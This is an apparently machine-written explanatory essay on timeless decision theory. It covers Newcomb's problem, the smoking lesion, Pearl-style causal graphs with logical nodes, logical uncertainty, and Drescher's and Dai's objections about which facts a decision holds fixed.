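# Timeless decision theory and the logical past: which known facts a decision should hold fixed

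## Newcomb's problem, causal graphs and uncertainty about mathematics

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2009 and 2010. Decision theory is the study of which action an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should take given what it believes and wants. Most decision theorists accept that the agent should take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should choose as though it were setting the output of the computation it carries out, wherever someone runs or predicts that computation, even if they made the prediction in the past.

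Before acting, an agent asks what would happen if it took each of the actions available to it. It will take only one, so the other questions concern situations that never arise. To answer them, the agent has to imagine a world that differs from the real one in its action and in whatever must change along with that action, while everything else it knows stays the same. The disagreement starts from the question of which known facts the agent may hold fixed.

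*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates the difficulty with a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will select exactly one action, yet evaluating the others requires a world in which a deterministic part does something it doesn't do. Logic alone doesn't settle what would happen in that world. The forum post *Decision theory* quotes an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, about a piece of butter that was eaten yesterday and never heated. Read as material conditionals, "if someone had heated it to 150°F, it would have melted" and "if someone had heated it to 150°F, it would not have melted" are both true, because their if-clause is false.

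TDT grew out of a few years of discussion, much of it on the web forum LessWrong. The computer scientist Gary Drescher had argued in his book *Good and Real* (2006) that a choice can matter through links that are not causal. Yudkowsky sketched TDT on the forum in 2009 and set it out at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Also on the forum in 2009, Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent picks the response that is best by its original probabilities, without first updating on what it has observed. Vladimir Nesov contributed counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment about whether an agent should pay for the sake of an outcome that a coin toss has already ruled out.

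### Newcomb's problem

Most of the argument uses a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and that Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A being that later writers usually call Omega, which has an excellent record of predicting people's choices, sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. Omega has already put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. Omega has since left, and the agent may now take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

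| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that Omega is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose, and that the agent cares only about money. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the action. This is conditioning, revising one's probabilities by taking a fact as given, and the fact here is the agent's own choice:

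- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an evidential agent one-boxes. It doesn't need a predictor anywhere near this good: with these payoffs, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent counts only what its action would bring about. Nothing it does now can alter the content of box B, so the probability that the box is full, call it *p*, has to be the same in both sums:

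- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

A causal agent calculates that two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever probability *p* it assigns to the box being full. Omega's accuracy affects this calculation only through *p*. An agent who is sure that it will two-box should think the box is almost certainly empty. If it sets *p* at 0.01, it expects $11,000 from taking both boxes and $10,000 from taking one. It knows that it is about to do badly, but it still two-boxes because it believes that one-boxing would be worse.

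The causal agent holds the content of the box fixed while it considers its options, whereas the evidential agent lets the content vary with the option. Philosophers have argued over which of them is right for more than fifty years. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a good argument for two-boxing. In it, a friend who can see into box B wants you to do well. She will advise you to take both boxes whether box B is empty or full. Since you already know what a fully informed adviser would tell you, you don't need to wait for her advice. The argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers tend to leave with a million dollars. Causal theorists answer that this reflects the options people had, not how well they chose. Similarly, people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the ticket didn't make them richer.

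Each theory also has a version of the problem in which its followers would pay to stay ignorant. Suppose someone threatens to show an evidential agent what is in box B unless it hands over $100,000. Once it sees the contents, it will take both boxes, so it can expect only about $11,000, like any two-boxer. If it pays, it can one-box in ignorance and expect $890,000, so it pays. Yudkowsky built the counterpart for CDT. In 10% of cases, Omega fills the box after the agent chooses. In the other 90%, it fills the box before the agent chooses, based on a prediction. A causal agent who cannot tell which case it is in will one-box for the 10% chance of causing a million, and so it collects the million every time. If a friend offers in advance to tell it which case it faces, it has to refuse, because it would most likely hear that Omega moves first, and would then two-box for $1,000.

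Yudkowsky took this as a very bad sign for CDT, but it is weaker evidence than he suggested. The friend speaks before Omega moves, so listening changes what Omega will foresee as well as what the agent knows. It is unsurprising that an agent declines a message with a harmful side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports a 2024 result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information, which need not contradict Yudkowsky's example.

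### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion is the standard objection to EDT, which many people would adopt if Newcomb's problem were the only test. In the lesion problem, smoking is harmless. It is correlated with lung cancer because a lesion, or in some versions a gene, inclines people to smoke and separately gives them cancer. Someone who enjoys smoking and doesn't know whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke.

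In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, smoking without cancer is worth 1 to her, having neither is worth 0, smoking with cancer is worth −9, and cancer without smoking is worth −10. The probability of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. Under EDT, smoking is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining is worth 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so she should abstain. Under CDT, her probability of cancer is the same whatever she does. Smoking is better by 1 whether or not she gets cancer, so she should smoke.

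Nearly everyone sides with the causal agent here. The evidential agent gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about a lesion it already either has or lacks. The philosopher David Lewis called this kind of choice "an irrational policy of managing the news".

Nozick had asked one-boxers to say how the two cases differ. In both, a hidden fact settled earlier correlates with the choice but isn't caused by it. Many causal theorists think there is no relevant difference. TDT is meant to supply one and so justify both one-boxing and smoking.

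### Causal graphs

That attempt needs a more exact language, and Yudkowsky took one, causal graphs, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to their direct effects, with no loops. Each node has a probability distribution for its variable given its parents, the nodes with arrows into it.

A small example, which is part of a larger one in Yudkowsky, has three nodes in a row: rain → wet sidewalk → slippery sidewalk. From the arrows we can read off how the joint probability breaks up:

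P(rain, wet, slippery) = P(rain) × P(wet | rain) × P(slippery | wet)

Suppose you see that the sidewalk is wet. Conditioning on "wet" changes your probabilities in both directions along the chain, making it more likely that the sidewalk is slippery and that it has rained. If you wet the sidewalk yourself with a bucket, it is also more likely to be slippery, but you have learned nothing about the rain. Pearl represents the bucket with an operation called surgery, which deletes the arrow into the "wet" node, along with the factor P(wet | rain), sets the node to "wet", and recomputes only the probabilities downstream. He writes the result with the word "do", as in P(slippery | do(wet)), to distinguish it from an ordinary conditional probability.

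The same graph illustrates screening off. Rain and slipperiness are correlated, but once you know that the sidewalk is wet, hearing that it rained tells you nothing more about how slippery it is. Knowing the middle node makes the outer two independent. Similarly, if one node has arrows into two others and nothing else connects them, knowing the value of that common cause screens off each effect from the other.

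Evidential and causal decision theory differ only in the do operator. For an action *a* and outcomes *x* with utility *u(x)*, an evidential agent maximizes the sum of *u(x)* × P(*x* | *a*), and a causal agent maximizes the sum of *u(x)* × P(*x* | do(*a*)). Yudkowsky's version of the lesion problem illustrates how much this matters. He replaced smoking with chewing gum because smoking really does cause cancer. In his version, a gene makes people more likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, but chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among non-carriers, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. To do the calculation, we also assume that half the population carries the gene, and that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers chew gum.

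| Probability of death | Chews gum | Doesn't chew |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the choice | 80.9% | 19.8% |
| Surgery on the choice | 48.5% | 55% |

Conditioning on "chews gum" raises the probability of the gene from 50% to 90%, which makes chewing look harmful. Surgery removes the arrow from the gene to chewing, so the probability of the gene stays at 50% and the calculation shows gum's protective effect. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, the agent's earlier state of mind affects both the agent's choice and Omega's prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the box. Surgery on the choice removes the arrow from the state of mind to the choice, so the probabilities for the box's contents are the same whatever the agent chooses.

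Defenders of EDT have tried to get the right answer about gum without surgery. According to the "tickle defence" of the philosopher Ellery Eells, an agent with the gene will notice its own craving for gum. The craving is already evidence of the gene and screens off the gene from the act, so chewing gives no further evidence of the gene. For agents who cannot observe their cravings, Eells added a second version, in which the agent treats its own tentative decision as evidence and then reconsiders, possibly more than once. But he held that an evidential agent who reasons this way will also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the defence does not justify both chewing gum and one-boxing.

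Soares and Fallenstein offer a case that they think it doesn't cover anyway. A program that trades stocks assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the program's behavior from its source code, finds out whether the scandal is real. She then sends a letter demanding $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse. When the letter arrives, an evidential agent reasons that paying means no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means a scandal and a loss of $150 million. It therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Before the researcher investigates, an agent who would pay can expect to lose about $100.2 million, and an agent who would refuse about $0.6 million.

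### Reflective consistency

When intuitions about the cases conflict, Yudkowsky's main test of a decision theory is reflective consistency. A theory passes if an agent using it would not choose to replace it with another. CDT fails this test on Newcomb's problem. Suppose a program follows CDT, can rewrite its own code, and expects to meet Omega next week. If it rewrites itself to one-box, it will cause Omega to predict one-boxing and fill the box, and it will receive $1,000,000. If it leaves its code alone, it will cause the box to be empty and receive $1,000. The program's causal reasoning therefore favors replacing CDT, at least for dealing with Omega.

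For a human philosopher this may be only an embarrassment, since people can't easily edit how they decide. But a program that can edit itself may replace the CDT its designer built in before the designer's analysis of CDT is of any use. The replacement may also be odd, because a causal agent has a reason to make itself one-box only where the rewrite can still influence the prediction. If Omega filled the boxes last week, the agent sees no gain in changing and will go on two-boxing.

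Yudkowsky restricts the test to problems in which all agents who make the same decision receive the same payoff, however they reached it. This excludes a problem in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a box only for agents who choose by alphabetical order. Every sensible agent would want to become one of those agents, but that doesn't show that anything is wrong with being sensible. Newcomb's problem passes because Omega fills the box for anyone it expects to one-box, for whatever reason. This is also Yudkowsky's answer to the complaint, which goes back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, that Omega merely rewards irrationality.

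Causal theorists can grant nearly all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction but still irrational to one-box, because an act and the disposition behind it must be evaluated separately. Both camps therefore expect the same behaviour from the self-rewriting program. They disagree about whether a theory of rational acts has failed if its followers have good reason to make themselves act against it. Yudkowsky thinks it has, at least on problems where only the decision affects the payoff. Someone who rejects this further premise can keep CDT.

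EDT does no better in an example that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. In a blind trial, a pseudo-random procedure assigns you one of two sodas to drink. One causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and its drinkers later receive $1,000,000; the other causes a desire for vanilla and brings no such payment. You then choose an ice cream, and you get an extra $1,000 if you pick vanilla. Of the people who pick chocolate, 90% had the million-dollar soda. An evidential agent picks chocolate because that choice is evidence that it drank the million-dollar soda. If asked the day before, the same agent would commit to vanilla, because a promise made before drinking the soda is no evidence about which soda it will get.

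Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had not encountered Newcomb's problem before. Three one-boxed, and all four chose vanilla. He admits that four friends' answers prove very little, but the combination of one-boxing and choosing vanilla is worth noting because people would bind themselves to it in advance, and neither EDT nor CDT yields it.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

The remaining ingredient is logical uncertainty, which the graphs above cannot represent. This is uncertainty about the result of a fully specified computation, or about whether a mathematical statement is true, before anyone has worked it out. Suppose a reliable source tells you that 678 × 987 is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you have not done the multiplication. You are uncertain which is correct, although nothing about the product is random and you already have all the information needed to determine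 it.

Yudkowsky argues that such uncertainty has to take the form of a probability, because people must act on it. Offer someone a choice between being shot if the product is 669,186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times running. A sensible person takes the first gamble, and by varying the second one could establish that her confidence sits near 50%. (The product is in fact 669,186. Her choice was still the right one.)

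Standard probability theory does not allow that 50%. Yuan (2016) explains why in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, using three axioms. A trivially true statement has probability 1. Logically equivalent statements have the same probability. The probability of any statement A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B". Relative to the axioms of arithmetic, every provable statement is equivalent to the trivially true one. So every theorem has probability 1, including "678 × 987 = 669,186", and any other answer to that multiplication has probability 0. An agent who obeyed these axioms would be logically omniscient, so it could never learn a product by multiplying, although it could still learn which way a coin fell.

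Yudkowsky defends the 50% with the usual argument for probabilities, the Dutch book: a person whose degrees of belief break the axioms will accept a set of bets on which she is certain to lose. But this argument also counts against the 50%, since a bookmaker who has done the multiplication is certain to win money from anyone who offers even odds on the two products. Yuan notes that avoiding every such loss is far too strong a requirement for a reasoner with limited time. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues weakened it in a method they call logical induction, which requires only that no bookmaker with an efficient strategy can win unlimited sums from the reasoner without risking unlimited losses. A reasoner of this kind eventually gives each possible value of a far-off digit of pi a probability of about one in ten, as most people would. The guarantee is about the long run, so it doesn't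 settle what to believe about one particular product at a given time. Yudkowsky leaves that open too, since his decision procedure takes probabilities for unfinished computations as an input, whatever their source.

Logical uncertainty matters for causal graphs because it can remain even after a complete inspection of the physical facts. If you could examine a die and the hand throwing it in full detail, nothing you heard from elsewhere would tell you more about how it will land. But if a calculator is about to multiply 678 by 987, you can check every transistor and still not know which digits will appear, while a stranger a thousand miles away can work out the answer with pencil and paper and tell you. A program in the middle of a decision has the same kind of uncertainty about itself. It may have access to its entire source code and all its inputs, but it does not know what the code will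 output until it finishes. Omega already knows the output because it ran the same computation yesterday.

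## The output of a computation as a node in the causal graph

Yudkowsky's solution to Newcomb's problem starts from an argument about calculators that involves no choices. He gave a short version on LessWrong in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) and soon after a fuller one in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009).

### Two calculators

Someone on Earth writes a letter, copies it, and sends one copy to Mars and one to Venus in sealed envelopes. If you haven't read the letter, you learn what is in the Venus envelope as soon as you open the Mars one. The contents match because they have a common cause, not because a signal passed between the planets. If you had read the letter before anyone copied it, you would learn nothing new about the Venus envelope by opening the Mars one, because knowing the common cause screens off each envelope from the other.

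Causal graphs have a general rule, called d-separation, for when two events are independent. Suppose neither event causes the other, you know the state of all their common causes, and you haven't observed any of their common effects. Your remaining uncertainty about one must then be independent of your uncertainty about the other.

We can replace the envelopes with two calculators from the same factory, each set to compute 123 × 456. You inspect both completely before they leave Earth, but you don't do the multiplication yourself. You know the state of everything physical that they have in common, so the rule requires your uncertainty about the two displays to be independent. But when you hear that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you correctly conclude that the one on Venus does too, even if light hasn't had time to travel between them.

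A graph in which the factory is the only common ancestor of the two displays must therefore be wrong. Yudkowsky keeps the rule and adds a logical node, which stands for the output of an abstract computation. Here the computation is 123 × 456, and the node has an arrow into each display. You haven't observed the node's value, so the displays remain correlated. When you read the display on Mars, you learn that value and can predict what the display on Venus will show.

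Leaving the node out would lose a bettor money. Yudkowsky's example uses the two possible answers to 678 × 987. Without the node, the probability that the first calculator shows 669,186 and the second shows 669,168 is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. A bettor who believed that would pay up to $25 for a ticket that pays $100 if this mismatch occurs, though the ticket can never win. She would also refuse to pay $2 for a ticket that pays $2.10 if the first calculator shows 669,186 *or* the second shows 669,168. She would value it at 75% of $2.10, or about $1.58, although it is certain to pay.

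The logical node behaves even more like a physical cause when the calculators are unreliable. Suppose that each has a small chance of a random fault, and that two show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086. Most people would conclude that the product is 56,088 and that the third calculator has malfunctioned. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand and each calculator independently shows the wrong one 1% of the time, the odds in favor of 56,088 are (0.99² × 0.01) to (0.01² × 0.99), or 99 to 1. We would reason the same way about three imperfect thermometers in one room.

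Yudkowsky was later less sure how to draw the graph for this case. In the discussion under Gary Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), he suggested that treating the faults as uncertainty about which calculation affects each machine might be more principled. A commenter there wanted to eliminate logical uncertainty altogether by pretending that you already know every product but are unsure which numbers someone typed in. This gives the right correlation between the displays, but it misdescribes the situation, since you have inspected the calculators and know which numbers they will multiply.

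Yudkowsky claims that our uncertainty about computations obeys the same rules of dependence and screening off as our uncertainty about causes, so one graph can hold both. This does not require numbers to act on matter, and he warns against reading the graph that way. We learn a product only from something physical, such as a screen or marks on paper, and never observe the logical node directly. An agent that already knew all of arithmetic would not need the logical node.

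### From calculators to choices

A program that meets Omega is in much the same position as the person who inspected the calculators. Suppose it has read its own source code and Omega's, and found that Omega's code contains a copy of its own, which Omega runs to make the prediction. The program doesn't yet know what it will decide. Its choice is correlated with what Omega did to box B, but neither physically causes the other, and the program has already observed their shared physical causes. By the argument about the calculators, the graph needs another common parent. Yudkowsky takes this to be the output of the program's decision computation, and he invited anyone who disagreed to produce a different causal graph that fits the same facts.

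He uses "computation" to mean an algorithm with specific inputs, so a computation has only one possible result. "678 × 987" is a computation in this sense, while "multiply by X" is an algorithm whose result depends on X. The new node therefore stands for the agent's way of deciding as applied to this problem with these inputs. The same agent given different inputs would carry out a different computation.

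So far the argument is only about what to believe, and a causal theorist can accept all of it. Yudkowsky himself says that using these diagrams doesn't commit anyone to his decision theory. CDT and TDT differ over where the agent performs surgery on the graph. A CDT agent intervenes on its physical act, which cuts the arrow from the logical node to the act and leaves Omega's prediction unchanged. A TDT agent intervenes on the logical node, so the act and the prediction change together.

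Apart from reflective consistency, Yudkowsky's main argument for intervening on this node is that the causal agent's calculation contains a false prediction. It uses a single value of *p*, even though people who take both boxes nearly always find box B empty. A causal theorist can answer that the calculation is meant to compare the effects of two acts, and that the agent can use ordinary conditional probabilities when it wants a forecast. I don't think the calculator example settles this, because it shows that the graph needs the node but not that an agent should choose as though setting its value.

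### The formula

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky writes the rule roughly like this:

argmax over *A* in Actions of: Σ over *O* in Outcomes of Utility(*O*) × P(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of universe)

- **argmax over *A* in Actions**: go through the available actions and return the one for which the quantity after the colon is largest.
- **Σ over *O* in Outcomes of Utility(*O*) × P(…)**: the sum that gives expected utility, as in EDT and CDT.
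- **this computation yields *A***: the supposition under which the agent assesses an action. It concerns the output of a computation, wherever that computation runs, and not the movement of one particular body.
- **□→**: the box-arrow, which philosophers use for "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". Yudkowsky defines it by surgery on the node to its left, which gives the probability of the outcome to its right.
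- **| rest of universe**: what the agent takes as given, including the code and inputs of its own computation.

The words "this computation" refer to the calculation they appear in. A program can refer to itself this way using a technique that goes back to the logician Kurt Gödel, which also makes it possible to write a program that prints its own source code. But self-reference could lead to an infinite regress. To assess an action, the agent has to model the world, which includes the agent itself. To model itself, it has to work out what it will decide, which is what it was already trying to do. Surgery stops the regress by letting the agent assume an output. The agent supposes that the output is "one box", works out what follows, does the same for "two boxes", and compares the results. Yudkowsky suggests that this may be why decisions involve surgery.

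Surgery also blocks a bad inference that Drescher had pointed out. Suppose action A7 is worth 7, action A6 is worth 6, and the agent has already assessed A7. It now considers A6 and reasons, "I always choose the best action, so if I choose A6, it must be worth at least 7." But A6 is worth only 6. If the agent woke with amnesia and a reliable witness told it that it had chosen A6, it could fairly infer that it had rated A6 higher than A7. Surgery, however, removes the arrows into the output node, so supposing that the output is A6 doesn't change what the agent believes about the reasons for choosing it, and A6 keeps its value of 6.

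### Newcomb's problem under TDT

If Omega, the predictor that is right 99% of the time, works by running the agent's decision computation, with a 1% chance of a fault whatever the output, then the logical node has one arrow to the agent's act and another to Omega's prediction. The prediction determines what is in box B.

Setting the node to "one box" makes the agent take one box and gives the box a 99% chance of being full. Setting it to "two boxes" makes the agent take both and gives the box a 1% chance of being full. One-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

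These are the same figures the evidential agent gets, but the TDT agent gets them by surgery on the causal graph, and the two methods give different answers in other problems. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion isn't a result of the smoker's decision computation, so setting the computation's output doesn't change the probability of the lesion, and she smokes. Nozick asked for a difference between the cases, and under TDT the difference is that Omega's prediction depends on the output of the computation and the lesion doesn't.

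Omega's accuracy therefore doesn't settle what to do. If Omega were right 99% of the time because it had noticed that people from certain towns one-box, its prediction would depend on the agent's home town, and an agent that knew where it came from would take both boxes. But even a slight dependence on the computation's output can make one-boxing better, because a full box B holds a thousand times as much as box A. One-boxing is better whenever it raises the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. If Omega ran the computation in only one case in a hundred and otherwise went by home towns, one-boxing would still add $10,000 to the expected contents of box B at a cost of $1,000.

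Many people feel that there is something magical about this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written about the apparent power to "control" events that are far away or already over, and Nate Soares replied that the sense of magic comes from a wrong picture of the agent. If the agent is one body, its influence on a distant copy looks like a force acting across space, but if the agent is the computation that both bodies carry out, their agreement is no more mysterious than two calculators showing the same product. This explanation won't persuade a causal theorist to one-box, since she can accept that her choice and the prediction have a common source and still think that taking both boxes gets her an extra thousand dollars.

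### Drawing the arrows

All these calculations began with a finished graph, and TDT includes no procedure for building one. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, and listed computations that depend on other computations, computations that are only loosely correlated, and computations that reason about others without running them, as a predictor of human beings probably would. A thought experiment specifies the arrows, but in real problems someone has to find them, and known methods could learn only small causal networks even without logical nodes.

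Yudkowsky defends TDT by arguing that CDT is worse off, because its advocates assume the probabilities that TDT at least tries to derive. This is only partly fair. A causal theorist needs arrows between physical events, and scientists can often find those by experiment, but nobody can change the product of 123 and 456 to see what else changes.

It is also unclear which computations count as the same. Exact copies clearly run the same computation, but most agents are at best partly alike. In a comment under *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Drescher imagined playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against Yudkowsky. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The two might reason alike enough to carry out a common computation at some level of abstraction, in which case each should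 cooperate. But Drescher wants points for Drescher and Yudkowsky wants points for Yudkowsky, and the common computation can't include either preference. Drescher was therefore reluctant to say that he *is* that computation. He preferred to say that he is a particular physical agent, and that if he were to cooperate, Yudkowsky would too. He thought this was the same theory in other words, but it still doesn't specify how alike two players have to be.

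The same difficulty arose with functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* discusses a critic's example in which some feature of a person tends to cause both one-boxing and money in the box, with no predictor involved. The post agrees that an FDT agent would take both boxes. The critic then supposes that another agent looks at the feature, sees that it will make the person one-box, and puts the money in for that reason. This version is hard because the agent could be described either as predicting the person's decision or as only reading a label. In TDT's terms, the arrow to the box should start from the person's decision computation in the first case and from the feature in the second.

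Yudkowsky replied that such worries aren't special to TDT. If you watched two strangers play the prisoner's dilemma, knew part of each one's source code, and heard what one of them had chosen, you would also have to work out what that implied about the other. An agent could reason the same way about its own choice. When Drescher asked him what it means for one computation to depend on another, he answered that D depends on C if, given what we know so far, supposing that C has various outputs lets us infer something new about the output of D.

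### Drescher's objection

Drescher argued that this definition is far too broad. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem from *Good and Real* in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor simulates what the agent would do on seeing $1,000,000 in the large box. In the original version, it puts the money there if the simulated agent takes only that box. In Drescher's modified version, the predictor also picks a very distant digit of pi and computes whether it is zero. The agent knows the digit's position but can't calculate its value, and so gives zero a probability of 10%. The predictor fills the large box if either the simulated agent takes only that box or the digit is zero, but not both.

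| Large box contains | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would one-box on seeing the money | Nothing | $1,000,000 |
| Agent would two-box on seeing the money | $1,000,000 | Nothing |

Suppose the agent sees the million. It can infer that the digit is zero if it two-boxes and nonzero if it one-boxes. The digit therefore depends on the choice by Yudkowsky's definition. So an agent who badly wanted the digit to be zero would take both boxes to make it zero, even though nobody can choose a digit of pi.

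The mistake becomes clear over many trials with different digits. Suppose the agent receives a billion dollars if the digit is zero, and takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty. It receives the billion in 10% of trials, whatever it does on seeing a full box. Without the billion, agents who one-box on seeing the money average 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100, and those who two-box average 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

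But logical inference has no direction. Any two of the three facts (the choice, the digit and the state of the box) determine the third, so if either the digit or the money is held fixed, the other depends on the choice. Drescher thinks the digit is obviously the one to hold fixed, even though the agent can see the money and can't see the digit, but the definition doesn't require this.

Yudkowsky accepted that this part of the theory was unfinished and saw two ways to repair it. One was to draw a graph of mathematics, with arrows from each fact to the facts it makes true. The other, which he preferred, was to separate what an agent learns by proof from what it learns by looking. The agent's only evidence that exactly one of the two conditions holds is what it saw in a box. The graph should therefore have arrows from the simulation and the digit to the box. Setting the agent's output then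 changes the simulation and the box but not the digit.

He admitted that the rule looked ad hoc, but he found that it helped with another problem. Omega tells you that you and agent X make the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma. X may be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and Omega may have noticed the match after simulating you both. In that case, cooperating would not change what is written on the paper. Under the rule, your choice and X's are separate causes of Omega's report, so you should defect. If instead you had studied your program and X's and proved that they give the same output, without learning what that output is, you should cooperate. One commenter rejected the distinction, arguing that if Omega is reliable, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible, however the match came about, and mutual cooperation has the higher payoff.

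Drescher doubted that proof and observation can be kept apart. If an automatic theorem prover displays a result on a screen, has the agent learned it by proof or by observation? He thought it had to count as proof, or TDT would make even worse mistakes. But then the predictor could derive from the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe that there is a million dollars in the box, and report this as a theorem. The original problem would then return even if the agent never looked in the box.

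Another commenter suggested a blunter repair, which would forbid any inference from one mathematical fact to another by way of a physical one. This throws away useful information, as a small game in the same discussion shows. The agent picks a number *C* from 0 to 2. A hidden computation has produced a number *E* from 0 to 2, and a perfect predictor has worked out the agent's pick, *D*. A screen shows (*E* − *D*) mod 3, the remainder after dividing by 3, and the payoff is 10 raised to the power ((*E* + *C*) mod 3). An agent that always picks one more than the number on the screen, going from 2 back to 0, wins 100 every time. An agent that may not use the screen to learn about *E* can only guess, and wins 1, 10 or 100, with an average of 37.

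Drescher wasn't sure that a causal graph of mathematics made sense, because causal graphs can't contain loops and mathematical statements often imply each other. He also asked why the causal graph would still be needed if someone found a method for working out what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. The agent could apply that method directly to the question of whether its one-boxing would lead to a million dollars.

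Wei Dai said that this was basically his own approach in UDT. He wrote Drescher's problem as a short program in which the agent's code, S, appears twice, once where the predictor simulates it and once where the agent chooses. The agent looks for the version of S with the best average result, without first taking into account that it has seen the money. It compares the two averages above and one-boxes.

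Drescher replied that Dai might have already built the answer into the program. Someone could write another version in which the predictor simulates S1, a separate piece of code that gives the same output as S. Changing S would then not change the prediction, so the agent would two-box, as a causal theorist recommends. Dai answered that S is a specific piece of code, and that in these problems Omega has given the agent enough evidence to know which program describes its situation. Drescher agreed that Dai's version was the right one. But the two programs describe the same physical events and differ only about what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise, and Drescher thought a decision theory should determine that rather than have it built into the program.

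## The logical past and what the agent conditions on

Drescher and Dai disagreed about which facts vary with the choice. A TDT agent also needs a rule for the facts that lead up to its choice, such as its code, its desires and whatever gave it those desires. It knows some of these facts, and an outside observer could learn about the others by watching what it chooses. The agent has to decide whether it may draw the same conclusions from choices it is only considering.

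### Earlier in time and earlier in logic

The logical past of a decision consists of the physical and mathematical facts on which the output of the agent's decision computation depends. In the causal graph, a chain of arrows leads from each of these facts to the output node. A fact is a logical descendant of the decision if a chain of arrows leads to it from the output node, and many facts are in neither group.

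The past in the ordinary sense is everything that happened before the choice. It overlaps with the logical past, but the two are not the same:

| Problem | Fact | In time, compared with the choice | In the graph, compared with the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | The agent's code and inputs | Earlier | Before |
| Newcomb | Omega's prediction | Earlier | After |
| Newcomb | The contents of box B | Earlier | After |
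| Newcomb | Taking one box or two | Later | After |
| Smoking lesion | The desire to smoke | Earlier | Before |
| Smoking lesion | The gene | Earlier | Before, but only through the desire |
| Smoking lesion | Cancer caused by the gene | Later | Neither |
| Smoking lesion | Smoking | Later | After |

Omega's prediction comes before the agent's choice in time but is logically later, because it depends on the agent's output. A causal agent holds the prediction fixed because the choice can't cause it, while a TDT agent lets it vary with the output. The cancer, by contrast, comes after the choice but doesn't depend on the output.

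In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky used the vocabulary of graphs. He wrote that TDT "does not update any physical or logical parent of the logical output", and he also referred to the computation's "initial state" and the output's "descendants". "Logical past" is a convenient name for the parents and their causes. The name can mislead because people tend to think of the past as known, while an agent may know little about its logical past. The smoker, for example, doesn't know whether she has the gene.

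The gene has its place in the table because it can change which computation goes on in a person's head, but not the output of that computation. A computation in Yudkowsky's sense already includes its inputs, so its output can't depend on anything else. A gene can no more change that output than a calculator's manufacturer can change the product of 678 and 987. Yudkowsky takes the same view of education and upbringing in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. They determine which person makes the decision, but the decision is still up to that person.

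### Condition, then cut

The agent first draws a causal graph that includes nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations. It then conditions on what it knows about the initial state of its own computation and updates its beliefs about everything else in the ordinary way. Finally, it performs surgery on its output node, setting it to each available action in turn. After the surgery, it infers nothing more about the logical past, but it recomputes the node's logical descendants, including any it has already observed.

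Surgery alone would often produce the right choice, but the agent conditions first because surgery discards information, and an agent that discards too much will make bad forecasts. Yudkowsky objects that CDT reaches the right act in the smoking lesion problem through a wrong calculation. The causal agent severs its act from the gene and then uses the gene's frequency in the whole population, even though the gene is more common among smokers.

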